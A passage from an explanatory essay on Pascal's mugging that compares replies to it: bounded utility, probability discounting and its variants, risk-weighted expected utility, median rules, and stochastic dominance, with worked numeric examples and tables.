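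He also considers why linear value seems natural. If saving 2,000 birds is worth a certain amount, saving 20,000 seems worth ten times as much. But almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, and most of what people can do changes the world's total very little. The curve could still bend when someone offers to multiply the world's population by 3^^^3.

Blair's main reason for accepting a bound is introspective. When she imagines a utopia and tries to improve it, each change helps less than the one before, and she seems to be approaching a best possible world. Someone who cared only about the number of paper clips would never have this experience, since one more clip would always help as much as the last. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging*, a recent survey of possible replies to the mugger, suggests that Blair's experience may only reflect a failure of imagination or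 the fact that humans happen to get used to good things. A commenter on her post worried about "utility death", in which people near their maximum care less and less about anything new.

The same commenter asked where the limit is. A low limit looks like ordinary insensitivity to large numbers, and an enormous one makes no practical difference. Blair sets hers far, but not wildly, above her hopes for humanity. If those hopes include the ten quadrillion future lives in Balfour's story, at 25,000 happy days each, they come to 2.5 × 10^20 days. Her limit would then be too high to stop Bostrom's mugger, unless extra happy days had stopped adding much value well before that point.

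### Turning down much better prospects

Suppose *B* is a million and Pascal can choose between five million happy days for certain and a 99% chance of a billion. The certain option is worth 0.9933*B* and the gamble 0.99*B*, so he takes the five million days, even though the gamble offers 200 times as many, or about 2.7 million years instead of 13,700. A larger prize wouldn't change his choice, because a billion days are already worth almost *B*.

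He becomes more cautious as the certain option improves. If he is sure of 20 million days, he will refuse a one in 400 million risk of losing them, whatever he could win. Raising the limit only moves the difficulty to larger numbers. With the limit at 10^16, he prefers 5 × 10^16 days for certain to a 99% chance of 10^19. Beckstead and Thomas show that a limit on value always leads to such refusals if one ranks prospects by expected value.

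A defender can say that nobody has reliable feelings about lives of 13,700 years. That answer seems reasonable as long as only Pascal's own life is at stake.

### One life and many lives

In the online discussion of his paper, Wilkinson found it at least a little plausible that individuals have bounded utility for their own welfare, but not at all plausible that morality allows it. Within one life, more days might add less for several reasons. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would eventually become tedious. Mennen asks readers to compare living another *n* normal years with living one especially good year and then repeating it *n* times, losing all memory of it each time. Most would choose the normal years, even if the repeated year is better than the average normal year. They care about how the parts of a life fit together, and at some point another day may no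 longer be able to improve the whole.

None of this applies to separate people, since one person's life doesn't become tedious because a billion others are happy. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that happy years have bounded value even for one person. They find a limit on how bad things can get still harder to believe, since further bad years don't seem to become less bad.

A moral limit can also lead to a choice that is worse for everyone it affects. If the earlier prospects are divided among 1,000 people, each can have 5,000 happy days for certain, or they can all take a single gamble with a 99% chance of a million days each. The totals are five million and a billion, as before. An altruist who applies the function to the total, with *B* at a million, chooses the 5,000 days. Yet each person would do far better in expectation with the gamble, and would prefer it even if their own utility had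 a limit of a million. Kosonen proves more generally that anyone who adds up people's welfare and then applies a bounded function to the total will sometimes have to choose a prospect that is better for no one and worse for some.

One might reply that a billion happy days are 200 times as good as five million, and that the bounded function only describes how much risk a person should take. This avoids saying that the billionth person matters less than the first. But it doesn't change the altruist's choices, so the 1,000 people are no better off.

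### The Egyptology objection

Derek Parfit objected to judging a population by its average happiness because the case for having a child would then depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. A limit on total value raises a similar problem. If the world already contains *W* happy days, one more is worth about e^(−*W*/*B*) utils. That is 0.37 utils when *W* equals *B* and less than 0.01 when *W* is five times *B*. A donor deciding whether to keep her money or use it to save a life might therefore give less after learning that the ancient Egyptians were happier than she had thought.

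Part of the problem doesn't show up with the function used so far, because extra happiness in the past shrinks the value of every future benefit by the same factor and so never changes which of two ways of helping people is better. But this function has no lower limit. If we count days of misery as negative days, their badness grows exponentially. With *B* at a million and a credence of 10^−16, Pascal would hand over his wallet if the mugger threatened him with 23 million days of misery. If he valued days linearly, the mugger would have to threaten 10^16 days.

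Pascal therefore needs a floor as well as a ceiling. The easiest way to add one is to reflect the curve, so that *x* days of misery are as bad as *x* days of happiness are good. But then how happy the ancient Egyptians were can affect which option is better. Suppose an altruist can save 1,000 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 2,000. If history has contained more happiness than misery, the total is on the part of the curve where extra happiness counts for less, and he should save the 1,000. If misery is well ahead, the total is on the reflected part, where each improvement counts for slightly more than the last, and he should gamble. Choosing a different curve can't avoid this problem completely, because only straight lines and exponential curves rank gambles the same way whatever the background total, and neither has both a floor and a ceiling.

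Mennen's *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior* answers that distant facts sometimes should matter. People respect the wishes of dead relatives, for example. Or suppose Alice and Bob are both in danger, you can save only one, and you learn that a copy of Alice is safely on her way to another planet. Mennen would count this in favour of saving Bob, because he has no copy. These are good examples, but in each of them the distant fact is connected to the people concerned. The happiness of strangers in ancient Egypt has no such connection to whether to save 1,000 people today.

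An altruist could instead apply the bounded function only to the difference his own action makes, which removes the Egyptians from the calculation. But if a thousand donors each chose five million happy days for certain over a 99% chance of a billion, they would together give up nearly a trillion expected days, even though almost all of the gambles would have succeeded if they were independent.

Mennen also considers a limit without diminishing returns. Perhaps every experience has a share of a fixed total, and its importance is proportional to that share. Value would then be linear but still bounded, and the past would no longer affect how much a present life counts. If you think your share is about 10^−100, a mugger who claims power over 3^^^3 times your share must be implying that your share is far smaller than you thought. You can refuse him if you give that claim a credence below 10^−100.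 Mennen doubts that such shares exist, and if they don't, he sees no reason to care more about one place than another.

### Muggings for people with bounded utility

Once Pascal's utility has limits in both directions, the mugger can no longer persuade him by naming larger numbers. He does better to make a believable threat to a large part of what Pascal values, for example with the gun that Bostrom's mugger forgot to bring. With *B* at a million, losing the remaining 25,000 days of his life would lower Pascal's utility by about 24,700 utils. Even a one in 1,000 chance that the mugger will shoot him if he refuses is an expected loss of about 25 utils, more than enough to justify giving up the wallet.

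How much the victim has to lose also matters. Suppose an altruist's value curve has both a floor and a ceiling, and the total happiness in his world is five times *B*. One happy day is then worth less than a hundredth of a util, while the worst possible outcome would lower value by nearly 2*B*. He would give up about 300 times as many happy days to avoid a given chance of that outcome as he would if the total were zero. A limit low enough to protect people in an ordinary world may therefore fail to protect people in a very happy one.

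Commenters on *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* found a related weakness in Kelly betting, a rule for gamblers that amounts to maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. A Kelly bettor never stakes a larger fraction of his money than his probability of winning, so he would pay almost nothing for a one in a trillion chance of a googolplex of dollars. But the logarithm of wealth has no lower bound. If a mugger threatens to take all but a googolplexth of the bettor's wealth, and the bettor thinks there is a one in a trillion chance of this happening, he should hand over 90% of his wealth to prevent it.

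The survey also describes a mugger who changes what his victims want. In its example, an agent has a limited desire for paper clips and does not care about staples or thumbtacks. The mugger could make it want staples without limit and then give it plenty of them, or make it hate thumbtacks without limit and then surround it with them. Neither outcome produces any paper clips, yet most people in that position would prefer the staples. If they care now about whether their future desires are satisfied, and those desires can become unlimited, their present utility may become unlimited too. They can restore the limit by applying the bounded function to everything at once, including future satisfaction. But then they must limit how much they now value experiences that will matter to them without limit when they have them.

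### What if Pascal isn't sure?

Few people can be certain that value has a limit. Suppose Pascal is 99% sure that his utility is bounded at a million and gives the other 1% to the view that every happy day counts as much as the first. If he averages the two views, treating the first happy day as equally valuable on both, a promise of 10^20 days is worth 1% of 10,000 utils, or 100 utils. The mugger's original offer in Bostrom's story was worth the same without a bound. If Pascal gives unlimited value only a one in a billion chance, the mugger has to promise 10^27 days. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, if people handle uncertainty about value by maximizing expected utility, any credence in a view that recommends such long shots will make them take long shots themselves.

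The averaging assumes that utils on one view can be compared with utils on the other. A commenter on Mennen's follow-up doubted that any exchange rate makes sense, because limited and unlimited value don't seem to be the same kind of thing. If the two can't be compared, Pascal could act on whichever view he finds more credible. But if a small piece of evidence then lowered his credence in limited value from 51% to 49%, he would go from refusing every such mugger to paying.

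Pascal can't use the same excuse if he accepts that there is a limit on value but doesn't know how high it is. Suppose he is almost sure that the limit is a million utils but thinks there is a one in a million chance that it is 10^30. A promise of 10^30 days then has an expected value of about 63 million utils for him, even though he thinks there is only a 10^−16 chance that the mugger will deliver.

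## Are some probabilities small enough to ignore?

Pascal could treat his chance of winning the prize as zero instead of limiting the prize's value. Under probability discounting, he picks a threshold, treats every probability below it as zero, raises the others slightly so that they add up to 1, and then maximizes expected utility as usual. He still thinks the mugger might be honest, but he ignores that possibility when he decides.

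Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the St. Petersburg game, proposed in 1714 that people should neglect very small probabilities. Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) defends this rule under the name Nicolausian discounting. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon suggested that people may disregard any probability of 1 in 10,000 or less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he based this on the observation that a healthy man of 56 doesn't worry about dying in the next 24 hours, although mortality tables put the odds at only 10,189 to 1 against it.

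### What a threshold does to the mugger's offer

Pascal's credence that paying will bring him 10^18 happy days is 10^−16. If his threshold is higher than that, he treats paying as the certain loss of his wallet. Promising a googolplex of days makes no difference, because the threshold doesn't depend on the size of the prize. He also refuses a ticket in the fair lottery with 10^16 tickets, and he avoids the divergent sums in de Blanc's theorem. With a threshold of 10^−15, for example, he considers at most 10^15 separate possibilities, and a finite number of finite terms has a finite total.

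How well this protects him depends on how far the threshold is above his credence:

| Threshold | Response to Bostrom's offer | Likelihood ratio that would make the promise count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Refuse | 10^12 |
| 1 in a billion | Refuse | 10 million |
| 10^−15 | Refuse | 10 |
| 10^−17 | Pay | None needed |

A mugger can easily get past a threshold of 10^−15. Suppose he asks Pascal to think of a whole number from 1 to 100, and guesses it. An Operator would always guess correctly, while a fraud would do so once in 100 tries, so Pascal's credence rises to 10^−14. The offer is now worth 10,000 utils, and by promising more days the mugger can ask for everything Pascal has. A fraud could try this on everyone he meets and ruin about one in a hundred of them.

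### Why ignore anything?

Nicholas Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, argues that some probabilities are small enough to ignore because precision has limits. Decision theory already requires people to ignore outcomes with a probability of zero. Smith argues that no such rule can require infinite precision, so it must allow some tolerance. He concludes that for every lottery in every decision, there is some threshold above zero, and a fully rational person need not consider outcomes with probabilities below it.

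Smith's rule only permits people to ignore very improbable outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that someone could pay a fortune to play the St. Petersburg game without breaking the rule. Likewise, Pascal could hand over his wallet, although most people think that would be a mistake.

The argument also doesn't show that 10^−16 is within the tolerance. Under Smith's principle, each lottery has some threshold, and the one for this lottery might be 10^−17. The precision a task needs usually depends on how much harm an error would do. By Pascal's own figures, leaving out the chance that the mugger is honest turns an expected gain of 99 utils into a loss of 1, so it is hard to call the omission harmless.

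Monton goes further and says that people *should* ignore very small probabilities, because those who maximize expected utility can needlessly end up, with high probability, "poor and on death's door". His reason, quoted in Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, is that one only lives once and so should avoid actions that will probably make one's life go badly. In an extreme version of this worry, from a dialogue in Kosonen's thesis, Satan offers to toss a biased coin every fifty years. Heads brings a thousand googolplex happy planets, and tails brings fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth. The chance of ever getting heads is one in a googolplex. Pascal thinks the offer is amazing, although it almost certainly means a billion years of torture.

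Monton gives a good reason to refuse Satan, or to avoid spending one's savings on long shots. It is a weaker reason for Pascal not to risk a single wallet, since losing one happy day won't make his life go badly. It also applies to probabilities that nobody would call negligible. Rethink Priorities compares a certain gain of 990 with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million and a small loss otherwise. The gamble has a slightly higher expected value, and a threshold of 10^−15 would not exclude its chance of winning, but someone who can play only once might reasonably prefer the 990.

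Kaj Sotala's LessWrong post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) proposes ignoring a probability if you wouldn't expect the event to happen even once in a lifetime of similar deals. Sotala imagines an offer of 10^100 happy lives with a 10^−21 chance of success. Someone who took one such deal every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion of them, with a 99.9999999998% chance that none would pay off. At the same rate, the expected number of successes for Bostrom's offer is about 0.0000002, so the rule would have Pascal ignore it.

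The rule still allows moderate risks. In Sotala's example, a lifetime has 1,000 units of time. One action takes 1 unit, has an expected utility of 2 and succeeds a third of the time. Another takes 5 units, has an expected utility of 20 and succeeds one time in 100. Repeating the first for a lifetime has a total expected utility of 2,000, while repeating the second has 4,000. The second should succeed about twice in 200 attempts, so its value counts under the rule and it is the better choice.

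Sotala says he doesn't know exactly where to put the cut-off. One expected occurrence per lifetime is probably too high a threshold, because people who followed it wouldn't wear seat belts. He also wonders whose lifetime to use, since a gamble that is bad for one person could be a good strategy for a species. The choice matters for Bostrom's offer. If ten billion people each took it once a second for 60 years, the expected number of successes would be about 1,900, and Pascal could no longer ignore the offer.

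### Cutting an event into pieces

A pack of cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders. Each is far less likely than the mugger keeping his word, yet every shuffle produces one of them. Someone who ignored every outcome with a probability below 10^−15 would have to ignore every possible order of the pack.

The same thing can happen with a serious risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse during the 100 seconds Pascal needs to cross it. We can divide the crossing into 10^15 equal instants, each with a 10^−17 chance of collapse. If Pascal ignores each of these possibilities, he ignores the whole 1% and walks across. Hiller and Hasan's mugger made a similar argument about the exact time of a blow to the head.

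Pascal could count every collapse as one outcome, but a later collapse would let him live slightly longer, so he would need a rule for which differences in value to overlook. Smith allows the threshold to vary from one lottery to another, so perhaps it should be lower when someone divides the outcomes this finely. But a lower threshold doesn't help if the mugger is waiting on the bridge and crossing also means handing over the wallet in exchange for his promise. No single threshold then works, because Pascal needs one no higher than 10^−17 to take the collapse seriously and one above 10^−16 to ignore the promise.

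Pascal could ignore unlikely *states* (ways the world might be) instead of unlikely outcomes, but Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that the result then depends on how one describes the world. For example, "the bridge collapses" has a probability of 1%, while "the bridge collapses in this instant" has a probability of 10^−17. The threshold doesn't determine which description Pascal should use.

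### Ignoring only the extremes

Another approach is to ignore the tail of the distribution. Rethink Priorities describes two closely related versions from Kosonen's work, tail discounting and stochastic discounting. Pascal ranks the possible results by value and, for each one, asks how likely he is to get a result at least that good, or at least that bad. If that chance is below the threshold, he treats the result as no more extreme than the most extreme result whose chance meets the threshold.

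With a threshold of 10^−15, Pascal now discounts only the worst hundred or so of the 10^15 possible collapses. The rest of the 1% still counts, so he stays off the bridge. The mugger's promise is alone at the top of the ranking, with a probability of 10^−16, so he treats it as no better than losing his wallet and keeps the wallet. Describing the possibilities more finely can't change either decision, because the parts of a result still have the same total probability.

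However, this assumes that Pascal has no other chance of such a reward. Suppose he thinks there is a one in 10 billion chance that he will get 10^18 happy days anyway, perhaps in an afterlife. His chance of getting at least that many is 10^−10 if he refuses and 10^−10 + 10^−16 if he pays. Both are far above the threshold, so the difference counts in full, and the mugger's promise is worth 100 utils again. The mugger can't gain much by promising more, since Pascal ignores any days beyond 10^18 if his total chance of getting them is below the threshold. But the original offer works on anyone who gives one chance in a trillion to a very long and happy afterlife.

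Ignoring states avoids this problem, because the state in which the mugger is honest has a probability of 10^−16 whatever else might happen. But in some lotteries every outcome has a small probability, and people clearly shouldn't ignore these outcomes, so a discounter needs a way to distinguish such lotteries from muggings. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise way of doing so, including tail discounting, leads either to fanatical verdicts or to circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help.

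### Small risks add up

Buffon's man could ignore the risk of dying each day, but over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, a daily risk of 1 in 10,190 adds up to a more than 60% chance of dying. One commenter on Sotala's post imagined a diet that adds a one-in-a-million risk of each of a million diseases. Another proposed an "inverse lottery" in which 10,000 people take tickets. One of them, chosen at random, has to pay $20,000, and the others receive a dollar each. Under Buffon's rule, everyone may take a ticket, and the organizer makes $10,001.

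A natural reply is to consider policies rather than single occasions. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* treats wearing a seat belt as a general commitment that reduces a lifetime risk of about 1 in 100, which is far too large to ignore.

The reply is less helpful when different people make the choices. Rethink Priorities discusses an example from Chappell in which an asteroid is about to destroy all life on Earth. Suppose a billion people can each make a moderate sacrifice to fire a missile that has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting it. If they all fire, they have about a 63% chance of success. But if everyone ignores probabilities below one in 100 million, nobody fires. Kosonen considers whether people in such cases should count the difference they make together, and what problems that would cause.

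These examples are less worrying with a lower threshold. At 10^−15, it would take 10^13 ignored risks to add up to 1%, and nobody makes that many choices. The collapsing bridge is a worse problem because it takes only one choice. But the mugger could overcome a threshold this low by guessing a number.

Smith's principle has another problem when combined with Weak Consistency, a principle Smith also accepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Yoaav Isaacs showed in 2016 that the two together sometimes lead a person to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

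### The jump at the threshold

Suppose Pascal's threshold is 10^−15 and the mugger promises 10^30 days. If Pascal's credence is exactly 10^−15, the promise is worth 10^15 utils and he should give up everything he has, but if his credence is one part in a million lower, the promise is worth nothing. A commenter on Sotala's post made the same complaint using the example of a person who lives for 80 years. If a nearly infinite harm occurs once every 79.99 years, preventing it should take over his life, but if it occurs once every 80.01 years, he should ignore it.

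One reply was that people don't know exactly how long they will live, so they should care less and less about an event as it becomes rarer. Another commenter had considered a gradual version in which people give an event full weight if they expect it at least once in a lifetime, less weight as the expected number falls, and none if they expect it less than 0.01 times. But when the harm is vast enough, even a tiny fraction of its weight outweighs everything else, so the point at which an event abruptly stops mattering only moves from once in 80 years to once in 8,000. The commenter feared that the only real solution was something like bounded utility.

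A bound on utility limits how much an option's value jumps when a probability falls below the threshold. If no outcome is worth more than 10^15 utils, a chance of 10^−15 is worth at most 1 util, so ignoring it makes little difference. But with that bound, Bostrom's offer is worth at most a tenth of a util, so Pascal can refuse it without a threshold.

### Choosing the worse option

Rethink Priorities gives an example of two missiles, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of stopping an asteroid. The results are identical except that whoever fires the first missile receives a billion dollars if it succeeds. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in 100 million sees no difference between the missiles and might choose the second, although it is worse in one state and better in none. Barrington adds that people who ignore a state will also be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller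 one.

Pascal could add a rule against choosing an option that is never better and sometimes worse. But suppose he can have one of two free missile launchers, with success rates of one in a billion and one in two billion. Each might succeed where the other would fail, so the rule doesn't apply, and he has to use the probabilities he was ignoring to prefer the better one. Rethink Priorities asks why he shouldn't then also use them to decide whether to fire. He can reply that he uses them only to break ties, which seems a reasonable compromise. It lets him accept a stranger's promise of bliss when it is free and refuse when he would have to hand over his wallet.

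Breaking ties isn't enough if Pascal ignores every outcome that is improbable on its own. Suppose a bet on a coin toss pays 100 happy days for heads and nothing for tails. A second bet on the same toss pays the same, plus a random bonus of up to one day for heads, with 10^17 equally likely amounts. The second bet is better for heads and no worse for tails. But each of its winning outcomes has a probability of 5 × 10^−18, so Pascal ignores them all and values the bet at nothing. He values the first bet at 50 days, so there is no tie to break and he chooses the worse bet.

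The three versions differ in which of these problems they have:

| Problem | Ignoring outcomes | Ignoring states | Ignoring the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer descriptions can change the choice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Another chance of the same reward can make the mugger's promise count | Depends on the description | No | Yes |
| Ignored risks can add up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Value jumps at the threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
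| Can be indifferent to a clear improvement | Yes, without a tie-breaker | Yes, without a tie-breaker | Yes, without a tie-breaker |
| Can strictly prefer an option that is never better | Yes | No | No |

### Trades that end in a loss

The afterlife example also shows that discounting violates independence, the axiom that lets a person judge each lottery in isolation. Pascal refuses the mugger's promise when it is his only chance of 10^18 days, but accepts it when he has another chance. Kosonen shows that violating independence exposes discounters to money pumps, which are series of trades that are certain to leave them worse off.

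An example with the mugger shows how this can happen. Suppose Pascal ignores the tail below 10^−15 and has a free ticket for tomorrow's draw, with a 10^−10 chance of 10^18 happy days. Tonight the mugger offers him a contract for a tenth of a util. Under the contract, if the ticket loses, Pascal will hand over his wallet in return for the usual promise. The ticket raises Pascal's total chance of 10^18 days above the threshold, so the promise counts. He therefore values the contract at about 99 utils and signs it.

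The ticket loses, which leaves him only a 10^−16 chance of 10^18 days. He ignores that chance and considers only the loss of his wallet, so he gladly pays 0.5 utils to cancel the contract. He is now 0.6 utils worse off than if he had never signed, and he would still have been 0.1 utils worse off if the ticket had won.

A more careful Pascal would foresee that he would cancel, so he would refuse to sign. He could instead sign and stick to the plan, which philosophers call resolute choice, but then he would give the mugger his wallet for a 10^−16 chance of bliss. Kosonen's thesis examines resolute choice and several other ways to avoid exploitation, but still describes this kind of money pump as a difficult challenge for people who want to discount small probabilities.

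### Who sets the threshold?

Buffon took his threshold from what men like him ignore, but that doesn't show what they ought to ignore. Smith lets the threshold depend on the person, the decision and the lottery, so he has no single figure to defend. A commenter on Sotala's post suggested one in ten billion, reasoning that at least one of the world's roughly ten billion people must be completely cut off from reality, and that he couldn't rule out being that person. Another replied that this scenario deserves little attention however likely it is, because if you were undetectably insane, you couldn't tell which choices would be good for you.

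Rethink Priorities compares the threshold to the 5% significance level in statistics, a conventional line that researchers accept because it limits how often they will be wrong in the long run. This is a fair defence of having a rough cut-off. But the mugger chooses the unlikely events that would be worst to ignore if he were telling the truth, so Pascal doesn't face a typical sample of them.

Rethink Priorities prefers to base the threshold on the quality of the evidence. The chance that a fair coin first lands heads on the hundredth toss is exactly 2^−100. Pascal's 10^−16, by contrast, expresses his uncertainty about what the world is like, and his evidence is too coarse to distinguish it from nearby figures. On this view, he may round a credence down to zero once it is too small for his evidence to support a definite number. The threshold can therefore differ between subjects, depending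 on what he knows about each. For example, if he has good evidence for the bridge's 1% risk, he can't dismiss it by splitting it into tiny risks, one for each instant.

This version loses one advantage of a fixed threshold, because Pascal knows the odds in the fair lottery with 10^16 tickets and so should still buy one. It also needs a reason for him to round down, since Russell's Pascal sometimes became more willing to pay when he allowed for his own errors. Rethink Priorities also offers a weaker claim, that rationality is more permissive about such murky credences. That is easier to accept, but like Smith's argument, it still permits Pascal to hand over his wallet.

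## Do rules about risk or typical outcomes do better?

Probability discounting ignores chances below a threshold and counts the rest in full. Pascal could instead discount chances more and more heavily as they get smaller. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility works this way. Her *Precis of Risk and Rationality* argues that rational choice depends on attitudes to risk as well as on utilities and probabilities, the only two components of the standard theory.

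### Giving long shots less weight

Suppose a gamble has two possible results, and *p* is the chance of the better one. Buchak's formula, from her book *Risk and Rationality*, then gives

value = *u*(worse) + *r(p)* × (*u*(better) − *u*(worse)).

Anyone who takes the gamble gets at least the worse result. The function *r* sets how much the chance of doing better, *p*, counts, and it rises from 0 when *p* is 0 to 1 when *p* is 1. With more than two results, the formula adds a term for each step up, weighted by *r* of the chance of getting at least that far. If *r(p)* = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r(p)* = *p*^2, the person is risk-averse, and a coin toss for 100 happy days or nothing is worth 25 days instead of 50. This squared rule values a gamble at the average result of running it twice and keeping the worse outcome.

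In Bostrom's offer, the worse result is the loss of 1 util and the better one is *N* days minus that util. With the squared rule, paying is worth

−1 + 10^−32 × 10^18 = −1 + 10^−14 utils.

Refusing is worth 0, so Pascal keeps his wallet. But a promise of 10^32 days would make the deal fair, and at 10^34 days it would be worth 100 utils before subtracting the price, just as the original offer was under expected utility. A more cautious function only raises the figure:

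| *r(p)* | Weight of a 10^−16 chance | Days that make the deal fair |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | 10^−16 | 10^16 |
| *p*^2 | 10^−32 | 10^32 |
| *p*^10 | 10^−160 | 10^160 |
| e^(1 − 1/*p*) | about 10^(−4.3 × 10^15) | about 10^(4.3 × 10^15) |

A googolplex is larger than every number in the last column. In general, if *r* is positive for every positive probability and utility is unbounded, any promise of more than 1/*r(p)* utils justifies handing over a wallet worth 1 util. Pascal could make *r* equal to zero for tiny probabilities, but that would bring back a threshold. He could also limit his utility, and with the squared rule the limit could be as high as 10^32 utils instead of 10^16.

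Risk aversion protects Pascal less against threats. Suppose the mugger threatens *N* days of misery if Pascal refuses, and Pascal has a 10^−16 credence that the threat will be carried out. The worse of two runs is a disaster if either run is, so the squared rule counts this risk as about 2 × 10^−16. Pascal therefore pays once *N* reaches about 5 × 10^15, half the number that would persuade an expected utility maximizer. A function such as 3*p*^2 − 2*p*^3 avoids this because it gives a 10^−16 chance of either a very good or a very bad outcome a weight of only about 3 × 10^−32. But it also treats a 1% risk of death as about 0.03%, so Pascal would take too few precautions.

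### What Buchak gives up

Buchak's rule gives up the independence axiom. She regards this as an advantage, because many people's choices violate independence in a case devised by the economist Maurice Allais. They prefer a million dollars for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Removing an 89% chance of a million from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so independence requires the same preference in both.

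The squared rule allows both choices. If one million dollars is worth 1 util and five million is worth 2, the first gamble is worth 0.99 utils, slightly less than the certain million. In the second pair, the chance of five million is worth 0.02 utils and the chance of one million is worth only 0.012.

In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak responds to an objection from Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg. They point out that receiving money is itself a gamble, since nobody knows how life with a million dollars will turn out, and argue that this makes it hard to explain the Allais choices as applications of her rule.

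Buchak's rule also shares a weakness with tail discounting, because another chance of the same reward makes Pascal easier to mug. If he already has a 1% chance of 10^18 happy days, the squared rule gives the increase from paying a weight of

(0.01 + 0.99 × 10^−16)^2 − 0.01^2, or about 2 × 10^−18.

The promise is therefore worth about 2 utils, twice what he loses by giving up his wallet, so he hands it over. The rule sharply reduces the weight of a 10^−16 chance only when there is almost no other chance of an outcome at least as good.

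A long series of gambles also weakens the effect of risk aversion. A single bet that is equally likely to win 2 utils or lose 1 is worth −0.25 under the squared rule, but a package of 100 such independent bets is worth about 41 utils. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, uses such series to argue that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer always to choose the option with the highest expected value. This doesn't help the mugger much. If Pascal met a million independent muggers, his chance of at least one success would be 10^−10. The squared rule treats that as 10^−20, so the promised 10^18 days would add a hundredth of a util, at a cost of a million wallets. Paying them all is worthwhile only if he expects more than about 100 trillion muggers.

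### Choosing by the typical outcome

Many people object to paying simply because Pascal will almost certainly lose his wallet. *On expected utility, part 2*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from this worry, with the question of why anyone should be content to "predictably lose" in a choice they face only once.

A quantile rule avoids such losses by ranking options according to the outcome at a fixed point of the distribution. The median rule uses the halfway point. The median outcome is a loss of 1 util if Pascal pays and 0 if he refuses, so he refuses even when promised a googolplex of days. Buchak's formula gives the median rule if *r* is 0 for chances below one half and 1 for all others. Since *r* is then 0 for a 10^−16 chance, no promise is large enough to make Pascal pay.

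The drawback is that the rule can ignore any outcome with a probability below one half. Pascal would be indifferent between a safe evening and one with a 49% chance of death, and he would prefer the dangerous evening if it came with one extra happy day. He would also save one life for certain rather than take a 49% chance of saving a million. Using a lower percentile only moves the problem to smaller probabilities. If he ranks options by their outcome at the 1st percentile, he ignores a 0.9% chance of death. He also turns down a 98% chance of winning 1,000 utils because of a 2% chance of losing one.

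The median rule violates independence too. A 60% chance of ten happy days has a median of ten, so Pascal prefers it to one day for certain. If each offer has only a 60% chance of going ahead, the first becomes a 36% chance of ten days, which has a median of zero. The second still has a median of one day, so Pascal now prefers it. The rule also violates the form of continuity that requires some chance of a great prize to be exactly as good as a modest sure thing, because the prize counts for nothing when its chance is below 50% and in full when its chance is above 50%.

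### Does the median work better over a whole life?

*Median utility rather than mean?*, a LessWrong post, defends the rule by applying it to many choices at once. Suppose a bet means giving up one happy day for a 1% chance of gaining 200. The median result of one bet is losing that day. With 69 independent bets, the chance of winning at least once is just over 50%, so the median is a gain of 131 days. With 1,000 bets, the median is a gain of 1,000 days, the same as the expected value. A person who applies the rule to a policy of taking many such bets therefore accepts them. The post describes the result as a clumsy version of expected utility maximization.

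This also makes ordinary precautions worthwhile. On any one trip, a crash is too unlikely to affect the median, so someone who judges each trip separately never wears a seat belt. Even over a lifetime, the chance of a fatal crash may be only 1%, but that can affect the median because other kinds of luck also change how many happy days a person gets. Suppose this other luck spreads the lifetime total along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5,000 days. A 1% chance of an early death then lowers the median by about 63 days, so a belt that prevents it is worth a few days' inconvenience. The rule is still insensitive to how bad the crash is, though, since an injury that left the person well below the median would count as much as death.

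By the same calculation, the mugger's promise raises the median of Pascal's lifetime total by about 6 × 10^−13 days. He would give up less than a trillionth of his wallet for it, whatever the mugger promised.

The post concedes that someone who faces enough independent muggings will accept them. At Pascal's credence, that would take about 7 × 10^15 muggings, or one every second for 220 million years. In practice even that might not be enough, because the muggings all depend on whether magic exists and so aren't independent.

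The result therefore depends heavily on how many choices he considers together, which the rule doesn't specify. One compromise makes that number explicit. It averages *n* outcomes drawn at random from an option's distribution and ranks the option by the median of that average. With *n* = 1 this is the median rule, and as *n* grows it approaches expected value whenever the expected value is finite. Pascal refuses every promise while *n* is below about 7 × 10^15, and above that the mugger can win by promising enough. The choice of *n* is as hard to justify as the choice of a threshold.

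### When one option dominates another

Christian Tarsney's proposal begins with stochastic dominance, a principle that almost all decision theorists accept. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every possible result, it gives at least as high a chance of doing at least that well, and for some result it gives a higher chance. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, illustrates this with two free tickets for a coin toss. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails.

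| Chance of winning | Heads ticket | Tails ticket |
|---|---|---|
| At least $0 | 100% | 100% |
| At least $1 | 50% | 50% |
| At least $2 | 0% | 50% |

The Tails ticket dominates, even though the Heads ticket does better when the coin lands heads. For any given result, the Tails ticket is at least as likely as the Heads ticket to deliver one that good or better.

Under Tarsney's rule, a person may choose any option that no other available option dominates. In Bostrom's example, refusing gives Pascal a better chance of ending up with at least 0 utils, and paying gives him a better chance of ending up with at least 10^18 − 1. Neither option dominates the other, so he may pay, but he may also refuse, however much the mugger promises.

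The rule gives up completeness, the axiom that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. It also doesn't require a person's preferences to satisfy independence or continuity across different choices. This makes it very permissive. The definition alone allows a person to choose a 51% chance of saving ten lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000. In *Infinite Ethics 101*, Sempere (2022) finds it absurd to treat dominance as the whole of decision theory, but would keep it as a backup for cases where expected values fail.

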